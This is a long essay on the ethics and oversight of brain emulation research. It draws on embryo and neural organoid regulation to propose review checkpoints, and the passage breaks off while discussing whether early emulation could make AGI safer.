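To develop a test for consciousness, a team needs some runs that would involve experience if software can feel. A test for suffering may need runs that involve suffering. Hurting many emulated mice to develop that test would work against its purpose, which is to help researchers avoid causing such suffering.

Researchers who grow neural organoids, small three-dimensional tissues made from stem cells, face a similar choice. *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey* (McKeown, 2023) describes two options. Under option A, researchers try to create consciousness in organoids to find out what conditions it requires, then keep later organoids from meeting those conditions. A few organoids might suffer, but researchers would know how to spare the rest. Under option B, researchers carry on with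 medical research, accept that some organoids may become conscious, and don't stop if that happens.

McKeown rejects option A. He thinks that effective treatments for some brain disorders will require assembloids, which join several organoids, such as a brain organoid and a retinal one. Assembloids will be more useful the more closely they resemble a person's brain and senses, so keeping them below the level of consciousness would mean giving up much of the benefit. Some research, such as modelling post-traumatic stress disorder, may also have to cause stress deliberately. He defends option B because he prioritizes relieving human illness, and he admits that this could be called speciesist.

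McKeown's reasons apply only partly to emulation. If software can be conscious, a team that wants to emulate a whole mouse brain can't stay below the level of consciousness either. But it could still use a test for consciousness, for example to find a sedated state that works, shorten the waking runs, or repair a version that seems to be in distress. Knowing where experience begins is therefore more useful to an emulation team than it is to organoid researchers on McKeown's account. His case for option B is also weaker here, because a project meant mainly to show that emulation is possible can't appeal to benefits for patients in the same way.

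In both fields, Option A also depends on researchers being able to tell when they have created consciousness. McKeown introduces both options on the assumption that they could measure this. Without such a measure, the experiments could cause suffering and still not reveal the conditions for consciousness.

The risk is much smaller for a test like PCI, because the team can compare waking with anaesthesia and doesn't have to hurt anything. Testing 20 versions of a mouse emulation in five states, at 90 seconds each, takes two and a half subjective hours. On the Rethink Priorities scale, with the pig again standing in for the mouse, the testing is worth doing if it prevents about 1.3 equally bad hours in a human emulation. The main doubt is whether the result would change how the later team runs the human emulation. If it wouldn't, even two and a half hours of testing is too much.

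To develop markers of pain, a team should first do as much as it can with people, who can consent and describe what they feel, and with existing recordings from living animals. It would then need emulated animals only to check whether a marker carries over to them, and could begin with a weak stimulus in a run of a second or two. I would not accept a programme that deliberately put emulated mice in severe pain to refine a marker. The results couldn't settle whether software feels, and milder stimuli would probably teach the team most of what it could learn.

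A forum post, *against making up our conscious minds*, raises the separate concern that learning exactly how brains produce consciousness might enable people to build conscious machines. A reliable list of the necessary features could serve as instructions for building them. It would also show a team what to leave out of an emulation that doesn't need to feel, such as a virtual animal for testing a drug's effect on heart rate. Which use becomes more common will depend on who has the list and what they want to build, so a team should consider both before publishing the details.

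## What staged review of embryo and organoid research offers as a model

A team that can't tell whether its emulated mouse feels anything still needs rules about what it may do next and who should review the work. Biologists have faced the same difficulty with human embryos, because people disagree about what embryos are owed, and now face it with neural organoids, which might one day be able to suffer. The embryo rules have been in use for more than 35 years, but rules for organoids barely exist. Organoids are the closer parallel to emulations, because in both cases the worry is about a capacity to suffer that nobody can see.

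### How 14 days became the limit

In 1982, four years after the first birth from in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the British government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to examine assisted reproduction and embryo research. According to *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), a briefing from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent ethics body, the committee asked how people should treat an embryo and set aside the question of when life or personhood begins. It concluded in 1984 that the law should give embryos some but not absolute protection, and that nobody should grow one in a laboratory for more than 14 days.

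The committee considered sentience and individuation when it chose that day. An embryo of that age has no nervous system, so it can't feel pain. The primitive streak, a line of cells that marks the start of the embryo's main layers, appears at about 14 days. Lancaster University's *Is it time to revisit the 14-day rule?* explains that the embryo can no longer split into twins after this point. Before then, it isn't settled whether the embryo will become one person or two.

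Warnock's committee recommended a 14-day limit to let some embryo research go ahead while recognising how strongly people disagreed about it. The committee didn't think an embryo suddenly acquires moral status on day 14. An American government ethics board had proposed the same limit in 1979.

Parliament put the limit into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. Researchers need a licence from a specialist regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), and must stop growing an embryo at 14 days or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first. An inspector can check the date in the laboratory's records, and the streak rule covers embryos that develop early.

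For its first 26 years, the 14-day limit stopped almost no research. When Parliament adopted it, the best laboratories had kept embryos alive for only five or six days, so researchers gave up very little by obeying it, and those years are weak evidence that the rule could restrain anyone. In 2016, teams at the University of Cambridge and Rockefeller University reported growing embryos for about two weeks before destroying them. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics now says that laboratories are destroying embryos because the law requires it and not because their techniques fail. The years since 2016 are a much better test of the rule, and the British limit is still 14 days.

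### The proposal for 28 days

The Nuffield Council held a workshop in 2017 on whether to review the limit. It concluded that there weren't yet good grounds for expecting rapid progress from growing embryos for longer. By November 2024, however, the regulator, the HFEA, wanted to let researchers apply, case by case, to grow embryos for up to 28 days, according to the British fertility and genetics charity PET (*UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). Parliament would have to change the law, including its reference to the primitive streak.

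Researchers want to study embryos between day 14 and day 28 because they know very little about this period. The embryo begins to form its organs then, and research might help to explain miscarriages, heart defects and spina bifida. From about day 28, researchers can study tissue that people donate after a miscarriage or termination. The supply is limited, but the case for growing embryos in a dish is weaker once this tissue is available, which gives the proposal a natural upper limit.

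The new limit would also have a visible marker. Briefly's *Human embryo research*, a digest of a 2025 article in *Nature*, describes the proposal to use the closure of the neural tube, the structure that becomes the brain and spinal cord. The article argues that researchers could study the stages before neurons and sensations arise.

That argument addresses Warnock's concern about sentience but not the one about individuation. Someone who accepted the 14-day limit because an embryo can't feel pain by then may be willing to accept 28 days, but anyone who accepted it because the embryo might still become twins before then gets no reason from the argument to accept a longer limit.

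Other critics think the change is premature. Researchers have been able to study the second week for only ten years, and nobody knows how closely an older embryo in a dish would resemble one in the womb. The HFEA says its board acknowledged that more work remained on embryos before day 14 but decided that, on balance, the case for an extension was stronger. PET argues that the present limit discourages even projects that come close to day 14, because researchers struggle to get permission and funding for them. If so, a regulator that waits for the second week to be well studied before extending the limit may wait a very long time.

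Each side can cite evidence of public support. The campaign group Right To Life UK says responses to the HFEA's own consultation were overwhelmingly against the change and that the regulator ignored them. BBC Science Focus' *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension* reports on a public dialogue in which 70 people spent 15 hours on the subject, partly with scientists and ethicists. Most supported some extension or modification, provided the rules were strict. Consultation respondents are self-selected, and a campaign can increase their numbers. The dialogue recruited a more representative group, but it included only 70 people, and after 15 hours they knew far more about the subject than most voters.

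In its statement on the recommendation, the HFEA stresses that the decision belongs to Parliament. PoliticsHome reports that the government has not formally responded to the HFEA's broader 2023 proposals. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics is now reviewing the rule again. According to its *Reviewing the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, the council is examining the science, the ethics and public views before it compares policy options. It planned to publish the results in autumn 2026, including those of a citizens' summit with more than 100 participants.

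The Netherlands has changed its embryo law but kept the 14-day limit. Bristows' *Human embryo research* reports that the Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a limit of 28 days. On 10 November 2026 the Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 to let researchers create embryos for research, according to Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026). Researchers could previously use only embryos left over from IVF, which are too old to show what happens just after fertilisation. The new law forbids anyone to implant embryos created for research.

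### Categories of review and embryo models

The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) has no legal powers, but laboratories in many countries follow its guidelines. The 2021 edition sorts research into three main categories. Work in the first category needs no specialised review, though researchers must report some of it to an oversight committee. A specialised committee must review and approve projects in the second category before they start. The third category contains work that nobody should do, because it either isn't yet safe or lacks a good enough justification.

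Growing embryos beyond 14 days used to be prohibited. The ISSCR removed it from the prohibited category in 2021, five years after the Cambridge and Rockefeller results, and suggested that committees could consider individual projects where the law and public opinion allowed it. An advocate of the 28-day limit cites this change in its favour in an article published by PET.

Embryo models, which researchers grow from stem cells, reproduce some features of an early embryo. A rule based on days is harder to apply to them because a model doesn't have to develop on an embryo's timetable, so its age may show little about what it has become. In 2021 the ISSCR required full review only for "integrated" models, which include the tissues that would support a whole embryo, and asked for reports on the rest.

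The ISSCR dropped that distinction in 2025, which simplified the rules but tightened them for some models. Every three-dimensional embryo model now needs a scientific rationale, a defined endpoint and suitable oversight. The society kept its ban on placing a model in a uterus and added a ban on growing one in the laboratory to the point where it might survive as a living being.

British law doesn't cover embryo models at all. PET and Cambridge Reproduction published a voluntary code in 2024, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics wants Parliament to go further. It proposes that the law should:

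- state that embryo models and embryos are legally distinct;
- prohibit anyone from implanting a model in a person or an animal for reproduction;
- create a regulatory sandbox, in which the regulator can try out flexible rules before making them permanent.

The Nuffield Council advises against simply treating embryo models as embryos, because a similar legal interpretation has effectively halted this research in Australia. PET's *Futureproofing ethical SCBEM innovation* adds that the Council also wants to prevent researchers from developing models that can feel pain or have awareness, if that becomes possible. A regulator can easily tell whether someone has implanted a model, but nobody knows how to tell whether a model can feel pain, so a rule against developing such models would need to rely on some observable feature instead. Researchers are still debating which features matter. Starr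 (2026), in *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?*, covers an ethical framework that Naomi Moris and colleagues have proposed.

### What organoid review misses

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published a report on neural organoids in 2021. They thought organoids were extremely unlikely to become conscious or feel pain in the foreseeable future, and judged existing oversight adequate for the time being. The ISSCR takes a similar view, and asks researchers only to report work on organoids in a dish, however complex the organoids are.

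In November 2025 scientists, ethicists, lawyers, patient advocates and journal editors met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA in 1975. The conference's account of the discussions, *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research*, came out in September 2026. Participants thought that current organoids are probably not sentient, because they lack the connections between thalamus and cortex that seem essential for consciousness in mammals, and because an organoid in a dish has no body to regulate. But participants also thought that if organoids did become sentient, the present oversight system might not detect it.

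University committees review one proposal at a time, so none of them can see the combined work of hundreds of laboratories. One working group complained that there is "no central repository" of organoid research and that nobody knows how much of it there is. The ISSCR has substantially revised its guidelines only three times in 18 years, and its 2021 edition didn't fully cover assembloids. The National Academies write a report only when someone pays for it, and may never write another on organoids.

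Animal research committees have a different problem when scientists transplant organoids into animals. They judge a procedure by how much it would hurt an animal of that species, assuming the animal's capacities stay the same. But human neurons in a rat's brain might change what the rat can feel or understand. Some participants suggested a broader review for these experiments, including agreed signs of distress that would require scientists to end the experiment, and perhaps special protection for primates.

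### Choosing features that trigger a review

Participants at the Asilomar Conference proposed that certain combinations of size, complexity and function should lead to a compulsory ethical review instead of a simple report, but they didn't set numerical thresholds. The table lists features that such a rule could use. The last column is an inference from how researchers plan these experiments.

| Feature | How far organoids have come | Can a committee check it in advance? |
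|---|---|---|
| Size | One to two million neurons | Approximately |
| Connected regions | Usually two to four organoids joined together | Yes |
| Sensory input | Little in a dish, though some organoids respond to light | Yes |
| Transplantation | Mostly into rodents; some human neurons respond to what the animal senses | Yes |
| Age | Nearly two years in a dish | Yes, if the plan gives an end date |
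| Activity | Coordinated firing across the organoid | No, it appears only as the organoid grows |

The result on light comes from research that McKeown cites, in which light-sensitive cells formed inside a brain organoid.

Size is the simplest trigger for review and probably the weakest. The largest organoids have about as many neurons as a bee and roughly ten times as many as a fly, but they have no senses or behaviour. Participants mentioned the bee as a reason to keep monitoring organoids, since many scientists now think that bees may be sentient. A size limit for each organoid is also easy to get round, so the rule would have to count the neurons in the whole connected system. If the trigger were five million neurons per organoid, a laboratory could join four organoids of 1.5 million each into a system of six million without a review.

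Transplantation and sensory input make better triggers for review. Researchers choose to do them, so a committee can review the proposal before the experiment begins. Both also give organoids contact with the outside world, which is what organoids in a dish most obviously lack.

Activity is closer to what people care about, but a committee can't review it in advance. Participants suggested tracking sustained rhythms, responses to stimuli and signs that an organoid represents its own internal state. A laboratory could agree to stop and report if it saw any of these. It would have to look for them and report them honestly, even though stopping would interrupt its own work.

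McKeown points out that consciousness may come in degrees, in which case there is no threshold to find. That objection isn't decisive, since Warnock's committee didn't believe that day 14 was a moral threshold either. But the committee could choose a day that was clearly earlier than any possible pain, because everyone knew roughly when a nervous system forms. Nobody can say with the same confidence how large or well connected an organoid can be before it might feel something, so any trigger should lead to a review rather than an automatic ban.

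### What the participants left unsettled

Participants agreed that the field needs continuous monitoring, but not on who should do it. An existing body such as the ISSCR or the World Health Organization has staff and a reputation, but several participants doubted that the ISSCR would revisit organoids often enough or had expertise in sentience. A new body could concentrate on organoids, but it would have to raise money before it had shown it was useful.

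They also disagreed about the science such a body would review. Some thought that giving an animal more human-like cognition would cross an important boundary. Others replied that the animal's capacities and whether it suffers are what matter, not whether its neurons came from a person. Some wanted review boards to ask how each project might be misused, while others feared that this would stifle valuable work. Patient advocates said they didn't want the research to slow down but did want oversight strong enough to keep the public's trust.

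Most working groups preferred guidance to binding regulation, and many wanted the system to be simple and "light touch". Such a system would be easier for researchers to accept, but it would depend on their goodwill.

The conference report recommends spending two to three years on a first draft of guidelines covering transplants into animals, donor consent, research that others could misuse, public communication and the move to clinical treatments. The list does not include whether an organoid itself might suffer. The report leaves the theory of where to set thresholds to a separate academic discussion, and the guidelines generally wouldn't wait for it. There is a fair argument for this order, because animals that receive transplants can certainly suffer now. But a committee with the new guidelines might still not know how complex an organoid has to be before its welfare needs a review.

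### Licences, grants and journals

The British rule is strong partly because one regulator licenses all embryo research, whoever pays for it. The ISSCR has to rely on funders, many of which require or encourage researchers to follow its guidelines, and on journals, which check that the papers they receive comply. Participants at Asilomar suggested that funders of organoid research could similarly make grants conditional on compliance, and that journals could ask for proof of an ethics review.

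These measures work on people who need grants and publications, which includes most academics. A company with its own money and no wish to publish can ignore them. A journal's check also comes after the experiment, so it can deter a laboratory but can't protect the organoid that was used.

American embryo policy shows how much research a funding rule can leave unrestricted. Kheriaty, who opposes embryo-destructive research, traces the policy's history in *On Embryo-Destructive Research*. Since 1996 the Dickey Amendment has barred federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos, but it left privately funded research lawful. After researchers first obtained human embryonic stem cells in 1998, government lawyers decided that federal money could pay for work on the cells as long as someone else had paid to destroy the embryo.

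### Whether a limit that moves is still a limit

Critics of the 28-day proposal can say that a limit is worthless if people move it as soon as scientists reach it. The record partly supports this criticism. The ISSCR kept the 14-day limit while nobody could grow embryos that long, then relaxed it five years after somebody could. The HFEA cites the new ability to sustain embryos beyond 14 days as part of its case for an extension.

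The laws have changed much less than the guidelines. Britain has kept its limit through ten years in which it stopped real experiments, and the Dutch Senate has just passed a law that keeps the same limit. In Britain, at least, this may be due more to inertia than to conviction, since Parliament has updated the 1990 Act only once. Still, a limit that requires an act of parliament to change is clearly harder to weaken than one that a professional society can revise.

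Defenders of revision reply that Warnock's limit was always a compromise between the value of research and respect for the embryo, so it's reasonable to reconsider it when the possible benefits change. In 1990 a 28-day limit would have helped nobody, because no laboratory could have used the extra time. On this view, the new technique is a good reason to reopen the question, but it doesn't settle what the limit should be.

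This reply is convincing only if a review can leave the limit unchanged, as the Nuffield Council's 2017 workshop did. However, repeated reviews can loosen a limit even when each one is likely to keep it. Suppose each review has a 20% chance of relaxing the limit and no chance of tightening it. The original limit then has only a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of surviving five reviews. A planned revision is fairer to the critics if it can also make the rules stricter, as the ISSCR's 2025 revision did for some embryo models. It would help to write down in advance what evidence would justify a change in each direction, so that a new technique isn't enough on its own to justify one.

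A rule with a date for revision should also specify what happens if nobody carries out the review. In the late 1970s the American government made federal funding for research on IVF embryos depend on approval from its ethics board. The board endorsed such research in principle in 1979, but its charter expired before it had approved any projects, and nobody reappointed it. The requirement for its approval stayed in force until 1993, so the government blocked this funding for about 14 years without having decided to. The Dickey Amendment, by contrast, lapses unless Congress renews it every year, but Congress always has, so the annual deadline hasn't led to a change in the rule.

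## Writing review checkpoints for an emulation project

A team that wants to pause its emulation project for review has to decide where to pause, what evidence to ask for and who should judge that evidence. British embryo researchers can find such rules in an act of parliament, but emulation researchers have no equivalent law and would have to write most of the rules themselves.

### What the law covers now

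The British licensing rules for animal research cover living vertebrates and cephalopods, and the EU's 2010 directive on laboratory animals has much the same scope. Chomanski points out that the main American law, the Animal Welfare Act, excludes rats and mice, the species researchers use most. On a plain reading, none of these laws covers an emulated mouse, because it isn't a living animal.

A British or European team still needs permission to record from living mice, and whoever reviews the request could ask what the recordings are for. But a company can avoid this review by using published data, as Eon Systems did for its virtual fly. It can then run the emulation however it likes, unless it has promised otherwise to a funder, a customer or the public.

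The philosopher John Basl, whom Chomanski quotes, complained in 2013 that research on artificial consciousness had no oversight designed to protect its subjects. Metzinger similarly complained in *Artificial Suffering* (2021) that no ethics committee, legal procedure or political party systematically represented the interests of future conscious machines. Both complaints still seem to apply to brain emulation.

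The field's own efforts are at an early stage. The overview of Carboncopies' *Ethics Framework* lists four themes: personal identity, moral status, fair access, and safety and oversight. Under the last theme, Carboncopies promises principles for safety review, transparency and accountability, but the overview doesn't give thresholds, name reviewers or say when a team should stop. In its December newsletter, Carboncopies (2025) described the framework as still in development. The topics it listed include informed consent and fair access for patients, but not the welfare of emulated animals in test runs. Carboncopies' *Ethics of Whole Brain Emulation* also has a form for reporting ethical concerns, and the foundation's ethics team promises to review them. A researcher could use the form, but the foundation has no power to stop another organisation's runs.

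### Rules a project could borrow

*Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (Butlin and Lappas, 2025) offers the closest thing to a ready-made procedure. It proposes five principles for organisations to commit to publicly. The most relevant here is a phased approach, in which an organisation should understand the systems it has already built before it starts on ones that are more likely to be conscious or to have richer experiences. It should assess each system several times during development, let independent experts audit the assessments, and consult outsiders on whether to continue.

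Working in phases guards against what AI safety researchers call an overhang, where a system has hidden abilities that a small change could unlock. A mouse emulation with one broken pathway might have an overhang, because repairing that pathway could suddenly make the whole brain work.

Butlin and Lappas also think that, for now, an organisation should develop a system it expects to be conscious only if doing so would contribute significantly to understanding conscious AI's risks and benefits or preventing its mistreatment. Under that rule, a company couldn't build a waking mouse emulation just to test drugs. It could if the project would also teach people a lot about how to treat emulations, though Butlin and Lappas warn that the desire for other benefits can distract from the risk of harm. If an organisation comes to believe it has accidentally built a conscious system, they think it should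 generally pause its work.

These commitments are voluntary. Butlin and Lappas accept that they may fail where the incentives to break them are strong, and expect laws to become necessary. Conscium, a London company with which Lappas is affiliated, funded Butlin's work on the paper, so the advice isn't wholly independent.

Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, would involve the law sooner. He calls a system a sentience candidate if there is a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and enough evidence to identify welfare risks and design precautions. He considers it reckless or negligent to make decisions that could cause a candidate to suffer without asking which precautions are proportionate. Citizens' panels could decide this by debating whether each precaution is permissible in principle, adequate, reasonably necessary and consistent.

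In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI*, Birch regards emulating an animal's nervous system as the most obvious route to sentient AI. He counts all adult vertebrates and adult insects as sentience candidates, and he thinks that if we find evidence of sentience compelling in an animal, we should take the same evidence at face value in a neuron-by-neuron emulation of it. Unlike a chatbot, which can learn from its training data what people find persuasive, an emulated fly has no such information. A good emulation of an adult fly would therefore be a sentience candidate.

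However, the emulation's engineers know what persuades people that an emulation is suffering. A team that wants to keep working has a reason to hide signs of distress, and it could remove an emulated mouse's grimace without removing the pain.

Under Birch's run-ahead principle, regulation should be stricter than today's technology warrants, to allow for what may plausibly come next. He proposes that companies should need a licence if their work creates even a small risk of producing an artificial sentience candidate, and that they should have to sign up to a code of good practice to get the licence. This could mean licensing mouse emulation projects while they are still working on isolated circuits. The 14-day limit stayed ahead of embryo research for 26 years and hindered it very little in that time, which is some evidence that early rules can place little burden on research.

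Metzinger wants a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He argues that nobody should risk a large and irreversible increase in suffering without very good reasons. Nobody can calculate this risk, because there is no good theory of consciousness, or of suffering outside living brains. Research into these questions would continue during the ban and could lead governments to lift it early or extend it. He concedes that this research might itself produce the first artificial suffering.

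Butlin and Lappas reject the ban partly because AI companies may create conscious systems by accident, and it would be better to have people who can recognise them. This argument is weaker for emulation because nobody would emulate a mouse brain by accident, so a ban that every country enforced would prevent suffering in mouse emulations. Their other argument applies better to emulation. They argue that research could show which features a system needs in order to feel, and engineers could then leave those features out.

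A narrower ban might keep much of that benefit. Birch suggests that if researchers create organoids that are sentience candidates, governments could ban that type and still allow other organoid research. A similar ban on emulating waking mammals would still allow researchers to emulate flies, isolated circuits and sedated brains.

Chomanski doubts that any central body can be trusted to protect emulations, because regulators are as morally imperfect as scientists. Interest groups can capture a licensing system, and its officials may know too little to make good decisions. He cites studies that found no effect of child protection investigations on children's wellbeing. He also finds little solid evidence that review boards for human research protect participants, partly because there are no workable criteria for measuring this. Nobody knows how well these boards work, so they may still be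 effective.

Chomanski's alternative is to let emulations earn money and hire protection agencies, or choose their own citizenship, so that agencies and governments would compete to treat them well. But this helps only an emulation that can compare offers and leave. Chomanski accepts that it probably wouldn't work for animals. It wouldn't help an incoherent human emulation either.

During testing, the team would choose between competing reviewers and would have a reason to pick the most lenient. Suppose each of three committees has an independent 30% chance of wrongly approving a proposal. A team that can apply to all three has a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of getting at least one wrongful approval. It therefore seems better to have a single committee for checkpoints, or at least a public register that shows each committee which others have refused the proposal.

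For emulated animals, Chomanski suggests letting outsiders sue on behalf of abused emulations and keep part of the damages. This would pay people to look for abuse, but it would also give them a financial reason to want it to happen. Lawsuits usually come after the harm, so they could supplement a checkpoint but not replace it. His suggestion for emulated humans is easier to adopt. If an emulation would be the same person as the donor, the donor could hire a protector for it before the scan.

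### An example with five checkpoints

The table shows how a project could turn these proposals into checkpoints. It is an illustration built from them, not an existing standard.

| Checkpoint | Trigger | Evidence required | Who reviews | What stops the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First closed-loop insect | A model of a whole insect brain controls a body and senses the results, or begins to learn | An estimate of the mouse runs it will save; a limit on exposure | An insect scientist and a modeller, both from outside the project | The project reaches its limit, or stops learning things that apply to mice |
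| First vertebrate | The first run of a whole vertebrate brain, including a larva's | A question that insects can't answer; a modelling method that works on a new fly without retuning | An animal research committee, with a modeller added | Signs of distress that the committee listed in advance |
| First joined mammalian circuits | The first two-way connection between brain areas, or any link to a working brainstem | Each part works alone; tests with replayed signals succeed | The same committee, with a consciousness researcher added | Seizure-like activity, or a PCI near the waking level in a model that should be asleep |
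| First waking mammal | Waking settings in a whole mammalian brain | Successful sedated tests; a plan for waking windows of a few seconds | A national licensing body, advised by a citizens' panel | Abnormal activity in any waking window |
| First human | The first run of a whole human brain, in any state | An accurate mouse emulation; the donor's consent; a protector chosen by the donor | The licensing body, advised by a new citizens' panel and the protector | Any sign of distress, or a request to stop from the emulation or its protector |

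The mention of the brainstem comes from Birch's rule for organoids. He would treat an organoid as a sentience candidate if it has a working brainstem, or an artificial equivalent, that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. The human checkpoint applies even to sedated runs because nobody knows whether sedation will work on an early, faulty copy.

No national licensing body for emulations exists yet, so a project that started today would need a substitute for the last two reviews. Funders could appoint an independent panel and pay out their money in stages, one for each checkpoint. Butlin and Lappas propose principles that they say investors and other funders could require, and a contract would bind a company to the rules before any law does. The contract should specify who makes the decision when the panel fails to meet, so that the project neither continues by default nor stays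 blocked for years because nobody appointed new members.

Eon Systems has arguably reached the first checkpoint already. According to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, Alex Wissner-Gross of Eon claimed in March 2026 that the company's fly was the first whole-brain emulation to close the loop from perception to action. Under these rules, Eon would have needed a review before running the emulation.

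Eon could have replied that its system isn't a full copy of a fly, as its head of engineering concedes. To prevent this, a project's rules could require a review whenever the company publicly claims to have emulated an animal. A company then couldn't tell investors that it had uploaded a fly but avoid review by saying that it had only built an animation. The rule would also encourage companies to follow another of Butlin and Lappas's principles, which is to avoid overconfident claims about creating conscious AI.

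### Looking for an equivalent of the primitive streak

The primitive streak makes a good limit for embryo research because it is visible and appears before any nervous system. Emulations have nothing like it because they don't grow. A team copies an emulation from a developed brain, can add the parts in any order, and can switch a sensory pathway on or off between runs. There may also be no useful stage that is clearly safe, since even a fly might be sentient.

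Metzinger lists conditions he thinks suffering requires, such as a conscious model of oneself to which the pain seems to belong. If he is right, blocking any one of them would prevent suffering. But nobody knows how to check an emulation for such a model, so a checkpoint has to use something easier to observe.

The number of neurons is the easiest criterion to check, because a team knows it before the first run and would find it hard to fake. But Birch warns against using brain size as a marker of sentience, and a model of a cerebellum alone can have more neurons than a whole mouse brain. Neuron count could still be used to decide which projects have to register, since registering takes little effort.

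Closing the sensory loop is a better trigger because the team chooses when to do it, so a committee can review the plan in advance. Most of the behavioural evidence for pain also requires a body that can act. However, people can have vivid experiences while dreaming, when they sense little and barely move. A team could also avoid this trigger by feeding the emulation recorded input.

A loop can also be trivial. In a video from September 2026, a simulated fly seems to play Beat Saber, a virtual reality game in which players slash blocks in time to music. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, reports that the video's maker trained the system heavily on one song and that the system hardly uses its visual input.

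A committee can also review the decision to switch on learning in advance. Birch counts sophisticated learning as possible evidence of sentience even in animals that show no evidence of pain. But people with severe amnesia still feel pain, so a model with frozen synapses might still suffer. A project should therefore add review when a model can learn, without reducing the usual review for models that can't.

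PCI comes closest to measuring consciousness, but a team has to run the emulation to get a score, and that run may put it in the state the reviewers are worried about. So the index is more useful for deciding when to stop a run than whether to start one.

No single feature of an emulation is enough to decide when a review is needed, so it seems best to copy the British embryo rule, which sets two limits and applies whichever comes first. An emulation project could require a review when it first runs a whole brain, lets an emulation's outputs affect its inputs, or switches on learning. Some harmless models will be reviewed as a result, so reviews of insect emulations should be quick.

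### How checkpoints can fail

The people who understand a project best usually want it to continue, and they will probably write the first draft of its criteria. Butlin and Lappas give the example of a company that ignores signs of consciousness because they would interfere with a product. They suggest appointing non-executive directors to monitor the company's commitments and using auditors who work for several competing companies. An auditor with many clients depends less on any one of them, but might still get a reputation for strictness that puts off the others.

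Outsiders could also set the tests. Carboncopies says no validated working model of any brain exists, and it is preparing a Brain Emulation Challenge to help produce one. It generates artificial brains whose wiring and behaviour it knows exactly, gives researchers data from them, and checks how well their methods reconstruct the originals. A reviewer could require a team to pass such a test before it tries its method on a mouse. Carboncopies wants emulation to succeed, so someone else should choose the pass mark.

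A team may also tell some reviewers that its emulation is accurate when it wants to move on to the next species, and tell others that the emulation feels nothing when they ask about welfare. Reviewers can hold the team to the first claim. If the team says its emulated mouse works like a mouse, it should have to treat the emulation like a mouse, as Sandberg's principle of assuming the most recommends.

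If one country adopts strict checkpoints, work may move to another. Chomanski worries that governments could narrow their definitions of abuse to attract research, and he isn't sure how to solve this. The problem is worse for emulations than for embryos because a team can send a saved state abroad in minutes and rent computers there. Metzinger's proposed ban would have to be global for the same reason.

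Grant conditions can still apply when a team moves to another country. Computing companies could also ask for proof of review before they rent out enough machines for a human emulation. This check wouldn't work for mouse emulations, because the simplest models need so few GPUs.

Reviewers may not have the skills to judge what they see. An animal research committee can recognise a mouse in pain but may not know how to read the logs of an emulated one, while a modeller may have the opposite problem. The field is so small that many of the qualified reviewers will be the team's friends or competitors. It would help to pay for training, and to test committees by giving them old recordings that contain a known seizure or pain response. If a committee misses these, it isn't ready to approve new runs. The test itself causes no suffering because it uses existing recordings.

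Checkpoints also have no effect on people who run a published model on their own. On 3 September 2026, Google Research and its partners announced a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with 166,000 neurons. Anyone can download the map and a simulator for the neurons, as Webb (2026) describes in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*. By the end of the month there were hundreds of demonstrations, including a simulated fly on a computer desktop and another connected to *Super Mario 64*.

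Webb feels uneasy about these experiments, though he thinks the simulated fly is unlikely to be sentient and wouldn't want people to stop. Mineault is more confident that virtual fly brains aren't conscious. He found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could locate don't run a full loop from sensation to movement. Both are probably right about these models. But someone could run similar experiments on a much better model, or on a simulated mouse brain, and a hobbyist at home has no funder or committee to answer to.

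Butlin and Lappas recommend that a team that believes it has built a conscious system should generally not publish the full technical details, though it could share them with vetted experts and authorities. For emulations, there is less reason to withhold a connectome than a model that is ready to run, because many researchers need the connectome for other work and it can't feel anything. A team should publish its failed attempts so that others don't repeat them.

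Anyone who has the fitted parameters of a mammal emulation can run it without going through the earlier checkpoints. Keeping the parameters private makes it harder for other scientists to check the work, and some people will fit their own, probably worse, models to the published map. Even so, a team should need separate approval before it releases a working vertebrate model, because it can't stop other people from running the model once they have the file.

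## Whether reaching brain emulation early would make AI safer

Every checkpoint takes time, and some people think a brain emulation project has little to spare. They hope emulated people could help humanity through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work. If they are right, a precaution that slows emulation research could make an AI catastrophe more likely.

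Their argument needs four premises:

1. An emulated person would have human motives, because the emulation copies the brain that produces them.
2. Emulated people could make advanced AI safer, either by doing safety research or by being the first form of advanced AI themselves.
3. More money and effort could bring human emulation before AGI.
4. The research wouldn't speed up more dangerous kinds of AI enough to cancel the benefit.

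### How the argument developed

In the early 2010s Carl Shulman and Anna Salamon proposed brain emulation as a platform for creating safe AGI. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013), Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg gave a different reason for hurrying. They thought emulation would be safer if it came sooner, while computers were slower, because its effects would be more gradual. They suggested more tentatively that it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them.

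Chapter 14 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives arguments for and against reaching brain emulation early, and 80,000 Hours has adapted its main points. Emulations may be easier to understand than other AI because people have long experience of human minds, and emulations might also inherit human motives. But faster emulation research brings one kind of advanced AI sooner, which could itself be dangerous, and the research may help people build less safe kinds.

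Emulation also might not remove the risk from other AI. If other systems can become more intelligent than emulations, people may still build them, and humanity would have to survive two dangerous transitions. Suppose that AGI without emulations carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and that the arrival of emulations adds a separate 5% risk. Emulations would then lower the total risk only if they reduced the risk from AGI to below about 16%. 80,000 Hours concludes that the work could be extremely valuable for someone who is pessimistic about other AI and thinks research would make emulation substantially more likely to come first.

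In May 2023 the Foresight Institute brought thirty researchers to Oxfordshire to reconsider the idea, because many people had begun to expect AGI sooner. The hope was for differential technology development, which means speeding up a safer technology relative to a more dangerous one. The workshop report makes the strategy depend on three conditions:

- AGI must not be extremely close.
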